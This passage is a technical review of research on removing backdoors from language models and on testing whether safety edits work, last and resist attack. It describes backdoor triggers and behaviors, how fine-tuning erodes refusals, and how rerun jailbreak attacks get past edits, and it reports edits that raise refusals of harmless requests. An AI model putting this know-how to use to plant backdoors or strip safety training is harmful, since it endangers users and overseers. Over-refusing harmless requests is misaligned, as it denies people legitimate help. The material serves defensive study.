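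| CROW | 63.25 | 4.49 | +3.55 | 0.38 |
| BD-VAX | 27.75 | −3.89 | +1.35 | 0.69 |

NEEDLE has the lowest average attack success rate on both models and changes their ordinary behavior least. CROW's rate is nearly as low on Gemma, but it greatly reduces the model's capability and safety.

The safety averages can be misleading. NEEDLE's apparent improvement on Qwen comes from one insult backdoor, where harmful responses fell by 28.52 points. Across the other five backdoors, they rose by an average of 1.2 points. The averages also measure change from the backdoored model, which may already be unsafe. The two Gemma models with insult backdoors gave harmful responses to 47.52% and 64.26% of harmful prompts before repair, and to 53.35% and 67.29% after NEEDLE. Plain SFT lowered the rates to 38.85% and 42.06%. A model that is already this unsafe needs a safety repair as well as a backdoor repair.

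OSFT is the most informative comparison because it uses the same knowledge of the trigger. The next table shows the ASR for each backdoor, in percent.

| Behavior and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, OSFT | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, "BadMagic" | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Insult, year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Refusal, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal, year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 0.5 |
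| Code, "BadMagic" | 0.0 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Code, year | 0.0 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 90.0 |

NEEDLE's lower average ASR comes entirely from the code backdoors. Excluding those, OSFT averages 0.25% on Gemma and 0.50% on Qwen, compared with 2.50% and 7.50% for NEEDLE.

The choice of training examples probably explains much of OSFT's failure on code. The code backdoor activates only when the trigger accompanies a request for code, and the data used to implant it paired other triggered requests with normal answers. OSFT used 100 general instructions for every backdoor, so the model presumably already answered most of them normally and there was little to correct. NEEDLE, by contrast, estimated its direction from triggered coding prompts. Training OSFT on coding prompts would make the comparison fairer, but Kim and colleagues report no such test.

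OSFT has a clearer weakness on the refusal backdoors, where it raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE. SFT on the same examples without the trigger raised them by only 2 to 8 points. Training a model not to refuse after the trigger therefore seems to weaken its other refusals too, as one would expect from the overlap between the two directions.

Someone who knows the trigger could reasonably start with OSFT, using prompts where the backdoor's effect is visible, and then check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. NEEDLE is the better choice when those refusals must be preserved or when the model's ordinary behavior should change as little as possible.

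NEEDLE also worked on a larger model and on backdoors planted through full fine-tuning rather than the LoRA used in the main experiments. ASR fell from 100% to 0.50% on Gemma-3-12B, 5.00% on fully fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, and 2.00% on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Harmful responses rose by at most 2.54 points. These tests covered only the insult behavior with the "BadMagic" trigger, which is among the easier backdoors to remove. In the main experiments, plain SFT without the trigger reduced its ASR to 22.5% on Gemma and 3.5% on Qwen.

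### Editing the trigger token or deleting it from prompts

Khilar tested a simpler edit on 17 backdoored versions of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. These models answered questions about capital cities correctly, but agreed with the user's wrong suggestion when a phrase such as "Sunset protocol:" came first. The edit takes one token that the detection method has recovered and projects its direction out of weights in the first six layers. It targets the trigger, whereas NEEDLE targets the behavior it switches on.

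The rank-one edit reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 14%, while one epoch of fine-tuning on clean data left it at 99%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 82%. The edit met all of Khilar's criteria for removal and side effects in 14 of the 17 models, and much of the remaining trouble came from the detector choosing the wrong token. In one model it picked "phase", which belonged to a harmless phrase resembling the trigger, and in another it picked "capital", a word that the ordinary questions depend on. The averages for the groups containing these two models imply that the backdoor survived intact in both.

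Khilar also compared the edit with a filter that deletes the recovered token from prompts. Across six further backdoors, the filter reduced average ASR to 5% and the edit reduced it to 10%. The two performed equally well on four backdoors. On the fifth, ASR was 23% with the filter and 59% with the edit. On the sixth, the edit did slightly better. Average accuracy was 88% with the filter and 86% with the edit.

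Kim and colleagues did not compare NEEDLE with a filter that deletes the trigger, but their data suggest the filter would do slightly better. Deleting an exact trigger returns the prompt to its ordinary form, and on ordinary prompts the backdoored Gemma and Qwen models showed the target behavior 1.25% and 1.92% of the time, compared with 1.67% and 5.00% with NEEDLE. An operator who controls every route to the model and knows the exact trigger can therefore start with the filter. The edit's remaining advantage is that it is part of the weights, so it still applies when the model is run elsewhere.

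### When the model may have other backdoors

Removing one known backdoor sometimes weakens others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with several backdoors each. To unlearn a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Unlearning triggers that changed the output to capitals or lowercase suppressed the French one too. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors working.

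The effect did not extend to backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Their attack success rate stayed near 100% when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor. Real attacks may also use fixed outputs, so successfully repairing one trigger does not mean that the model has no other backdoors.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, also removed backdoors from CLIP image models by subtraction. They trained a backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images, then subtracted a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 2% in all nine tests, and the models kept at least 94% of their accuracy on clean images. For unknown triggers in merged models, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, subtract the weight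 change caused by a backdoor the defender created. Subtraction was less precise in Khilar's language models, where removing a general tendency to agree with users lowered ASR to 3% but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 points.

### Reversing a malicious edit

An attacker may also have edited the model, for example to plant a false fact with ROME. If the edit changed only one matrix and a trusted copy of the original model exists, copying that matrix back undoes the edit. This does not work for backdoors that fine-tuning has spread through the network. When Khilar restored all the early-layer weights that the detection method had examined, the attack success rate was still 97%.

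Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, developed a method that works without the original matrix. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

W′ = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + s₃p₃q₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit adds a rank-one matrix strong enough to force a new answer, so much of the edit should appear among the largest terms. The method drops the few largest terms and keeps the rest. In GPT2-XL, the largest term had almost the same direction as the edit, and dropping it restored the original answer in 87.10% of cases. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several terms, and dropping only the largest restored the original answer in 5.48% of cases.

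Dropping more terms gave best results of 94.52% on GPT2-XL, 80.00% on both GPT-J and Llama 3, and 62.90% on Qwen2.5, where the false answer still appeared about a quarter of the time. Results were similar for any number of dropped terms from 10 to 15, so someone repairing a model could choose a workable number without knowing the planted fact. Youssef and colleagues also trained models to predict the planted answer from the edited matrix, with at least 88% accuracy on the kinds of facts used in training.

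These experiments tested false facts and scored only the next token. They did not test a trigger that switches on a longer behavior. Lamparth and Reuel warn that their findings on backdoors from poisoned training data do not apply to backdoors made by editing matrices directly. Neither study, then, covers a backdoor planted with BadEdit.

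## Testing whether a safety edit is real and whether it lasts

Most published scores for safety edits come from running a classifier on a freshly edited model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. Those scores aren't enough for anyone about to rely on an edit. The checks below start with the quickest, so that a bad edit fails before anyone spends much time on it.

### Refusals and broken output

A safety classifier looks for harmful content, so it counts gibberish as safe even when the model has not refused a harmful request. Dong, Tang and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. In their example, a model answers a request for help hacking an ATM with "Car. Car. Car. Car."

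To see how common the problem is, they edited six models with DINM and FT-M on 50 SafeEdit items. They tried five learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻³, with 1 to 15 training steps, and counted unsafe and repetitive answers separately. With DINM at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and ten steps, the settings Wang and colleagues used for LLaMA2, unsafe answers almost disappeared. But Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition, and only Qwen2-7B still wrote normally.

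That test is hard on Mistral, for which Wang and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times smaller. But weaker edits, which made Mistral repeat itself less, also left more of its answers unsafe, and at low learning rates extra steps helped only moderately. The other models showed the same trade-off with both editors, except that Qwen2-7B broke down only under FT-M. Wang and colleagues had themselves listed as a limitation that DINM often makes models repeat sentences.

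Dong and colleagues add unsafe and repetitive answers together as failures and choose the settings that minimize the total. The best DINM settings were two steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Mistral-7B and thirteen steps at 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwen2-7B, so settings that suit one model may ruin another. The tuned edits also performed differently on a second set of test prompts, sometimes much worse. Anyone repairing a model should therefore tune on one set of prompts and confirm the result on another.

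Their detector catches only extreme repetition, so varied nonsense can still pass. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ProFS, gives an example. On GPT-2 Medium, ProFS lowered the toxicity score from 48.00% to 26.83%, while perplexity rose only from 29.70 to 32.50. Without the step that protects the direction associated with common words, toxicity fell to 9.91%, but perplexity reached 94.89 and the model continued "The quick brown fox" with "urchin (Phacronictes alb". Reading a few dozen answers in full or measuring perplexity on ordinary text would expose an edit like this. The sample should include harmless questions, since a fluent model may be refusing those too.

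### Several edits in one model

Dong and colleagues tested whether DINM could correct ten harmful answers in sequence, making each edit on top of the previous one and testing all ten cases after every edit. Failures fell steadily only on Llama2-7B. Outputs became much more repetitive on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Ministral-8B stayed coherent, but its edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. The study used one random order of edits, so the exact turning points may shift with another order.

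DINM lacks the safeguards that let fact editors such as MEMIT make thousands of changes. Each new edit can retrain the same matrix, and nothing in the loss preserves earlier refusals. Since one DINM edit often works on other harmful questions too, anyone repairing a model should check whether the first edit already covers the remaining cases. If several still fail, fine-tuning on all of them together is probably safer.

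### Other languages

Dong and colleagues tested edits across languages using 60 SafeEdit items and 40 from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. They translated all 100 from English into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When they edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently. DINM worked much less well on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and sometimes made a model less safe. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, and Qwen2-7B with DINM was again the main exception.

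Human annotators checked some of the Qwen2-7B results. The table shows how many of the 100 answers they judged unsafe.

| Language of edit and test | Unedited | DINM | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and tested in English | 88 | 3 | 29 |
| Edited and tested in Chinese | 90 | 3 | 82 |
| Edited in English, tested in Chinese | 90 | 2 | 41 |

An FT-M edit in English improved the model's safety in Chinese more than an FT-M edit in Chinese did. Because results in one language don't reliably predict results in another, the test set should cover every language the model can answer in, including those its owner doesn't expect users to write in.

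### Comparison with SFT and DPO

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with alignment fine-tuning (SFT and DPO) on a separate SafeEdit test set. The safety score below averages the results for harmful questions asked alone and for new questions in new attack prompts. The DINM figures average three edits, each made from a single example, while SFT and DPO used far more data. All scores except summarization are percentages.

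| Model and method | Safety | Question answering | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, unedited | 65.93 | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| SFT | 81.30 | 54.63 | 24.05 |
| DPO | 84.20 | 50.14 | 24.09 |
| DINM | 92.20 | 51.62 | 19.75 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, unedited | 47.96 | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| SFT | 87.53 | 10.25 | 20.59 |
| DPO | 93.70 | 6.12 | 17.48 |
| DINM | 97.12 | 42.88 | 15.16 |

DINM has the best safety score on both models, by 8 points over DPO on LLaMA2 and by about 3 on Mistral. The suffix helped DINM reach these scores, so anyone repeating the comparison should append it for every method.

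Mistral scored only 10.25% on question answering after SFT and 6.12% after DPO. These low scores probably reflect how Wang and colleagues trained the model more than any general effect of fine-tuning, since SFT lowered LLaMA2's score by only half a point. Uppaal and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with DPO, using 2,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, and its average over seven general tasks rose slightly, from 64.23% to 65.32%. They were training the model to produce less toxic text, not to refuse requests, but their result shows that DPO can preserve a model's general performance.

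A fairer comparison would hold general ability constant. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a method that turns a direction in the hidden states into many small rank-one edits. At equal performance on ordinary tasks, the method was 17.2% better on safety than the strongest method that adjusts hidden states during generation. A team choosing between DINM and fine-tuning could try several settings of each, then compare the safest model from each that still answers ordinary questions acceptably.

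### The claim that editing erases toxicity

Wang and colleagues also argue that DINM partly erases toxicity from the model, whereas SFT and DPO leave it in place and bypass it. If so, DINM's edits should hold up better against unfamiliar attacks. Their evidence comes from a probe, a direction they trained to measure how toxic a set of weights is. After DINM, the toxic region in Mistral scored 2.72% lower and its inputs stayed the same. After SFT and DPO, the region's score hardly changed, but its inputs shifted considerably.

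Much of this contrast follows from how the methods work. DINM trains only the toxic region and freezes everything before it, so the same text must produce the same inputs to that region. Fine-tuning usually spreads its changes over many matrices, which alters the inputs and leaves each matrix close to what it was. The rest of the contrast is the 2.72% fall, which is small compared with a rise in safe answers from about 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism hypothetical, but *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as demonstrated by their analysis and describes DINM's changes as permanent. SFT and DPO also change weights, and their changes last just as long as DINM's, until someone trains the model again.

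Later work also suggests that DPO does more than avoid a few toxic parts of the model. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models before and after DPO. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 MLP neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO values. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, when it should have reproduced most of it if DPO worked by quieting these neurons. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, some of which promoted non-toxic text. Transferring the shifts of four much larger groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two.

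Uppaal and colleagues argue that an edit, ProFS, can do much the same thing as DPO. In a simplified model, both ProFS and the first step of DPO depend on differences between the toxic and non-toxic text in each pair, but DPO averages these differences and needs many pairs for the noise to cancel out. With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity to 26.83%, while DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it only to 36.36%.

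ProFS also tolerates wrong labels. The directions it removes depend on the sum of the products ttᵀ, where t is the difference between the model's internal states for the two texts in a pair. Swapping a pair's labels turns t into −t, which leaves the sum unchanged because (−t)(−t)ᵀ = ttᵀ. ProFS worked almost as well with half of the labels wrong. Its link to DPO covers only the first step of DPO training, which takes many steps. Still, these experiments support a practical advantage for editing, which needs less data than fine-tuning and tolerates worse data. They give no reason to expect an edit to remove anything that fine-tuning cannot.

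### Further training

No one appears to have published a study that remeasures a DINM-edited model's refusals after fine-tuning. The best evidence on how long edits last comes from factual edits, so applying it to safety edits is an inference. The table shows the percentage of successful edits in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on models that were given 100 factual edits and then trained in commonsense reasoning.

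| Model and editor | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 86.03 | 76.30 | 22.67 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.33 | 57.96 | 21.83 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.07 | 88.79 | 97.95 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.33 | 84.74 | 98.50 |

GPT-J kept nearly all its edits under full fine-tuning, while Llama 2 lost about three quarters of them, even though the training data did not contradict the edits. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moves a model's hidden states much further than editing does, and in an almost unrelated direction, so it can erase an edit by accident. Refusals may be even easier to erase, because ordinary instruction data is mostly requests followed by helpful answers.

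Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that edited facts faded faster during fine-tuning than facts from GPT-2 XL's original training. They prevented this by training only the layers after layer 40 of 48, well above the edit in layer 1. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite when they froze the edited layers of Llama 2. The success rate of 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 96% to 72%, compared with 98% when they trained every layer. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang edited a single layer, while AlphaEdit spreads each change over several. DINM also edits a single layer, but usually one at or near the top of the network, so there would be few or no layers above it to train.

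The closest direct evidence on safety comes from image generators. The 2025 study *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* examines edits that remove unsafe content from text-to-image models. One edit raised the number of safe images from 28 to 36 and cut unsafe ones from 10 to 2, but later fine-tuning partly reversed such gains. Of 43 images labeled safe after an edit, 12 received a different label after fine-tuning.

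Further training also weakens alignment fine-tuning. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) aligned LLaMA-2-7B with DPO and then trained it on harmless instruction data. The model complied with 32% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca and 52% after training on Dolly. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72% to 79% of harmful requests after LoRA training on harmful data. More alignment data reduces the damage. In *LoX*, compliance after training on school mathematics was 33% for a model aligned on 22,500 examples and 15% for one aligned on 65,600. This gives reason to doubt that an edit from one example would outlast thorough alignment training, though nobody has compared the two directly.

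LoX itself is a weight edit that makes alignment last longer. It takes the change ΔW that alignment made to each matrix, finds the k directions in which that change is strongest, and adds more of the change along them:

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α · Proj_k(ΔW)

Perin and colleagues used k = 6 and α = 1.25, which made the change along those six directions 2.25 times as large. Compliance fell to 9% after further training on Alpaca and 7% after Dolly. The method needs the weights from both before and after alignment. An owner who controls the later training can more simply mix in safety examples. With 2.5% safety examples, compliance was 4% after Alpaca and zero after Dolly.

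Developers can also repair the model after training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights. For a DINM edit, the obvious course is to finish all other training before editing, and to keep the example used for the edit so that it can be repeated after the next round of training.

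### Attacks renewed against the edited model

SafeEdit's attack prompts are fixed, so DINM's scores don't cover attacks adapted to the edited model, which a determined attacker would use. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tested such attacks on a different kind of weight edit. They looked for attention heads that respond to harmful words, and for heads and MLP neurons that push the model toward refusing. Their edit, which requires no training, doubles the output weights of the top 3% of these heads and, in some models, multiplies those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5.

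The study first tested the edits with an automated attack prepared against the original models, then reran the attack from scratch against each edited model. Under the rerun attack, the edits raised the average share of safe answers across six models from 43% to 71%. The improvement is real but smaller than the first test suggested. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe answers 89% of the time under the first attack and 70% under the rerun, and Mistral-7B fell from 87% to 62%. Guanaco-7B, a model with weak safety training, fell from 45% to 18%, not far above the 10% it scored without the edit.

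The edits also made five of the six models more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral's refusal rate on these rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, although LLaMA2's fell from 69.4% to 64.2%. Chu and colleagues leave open whether the scaled weights would keep their effect after further fine-tuning.
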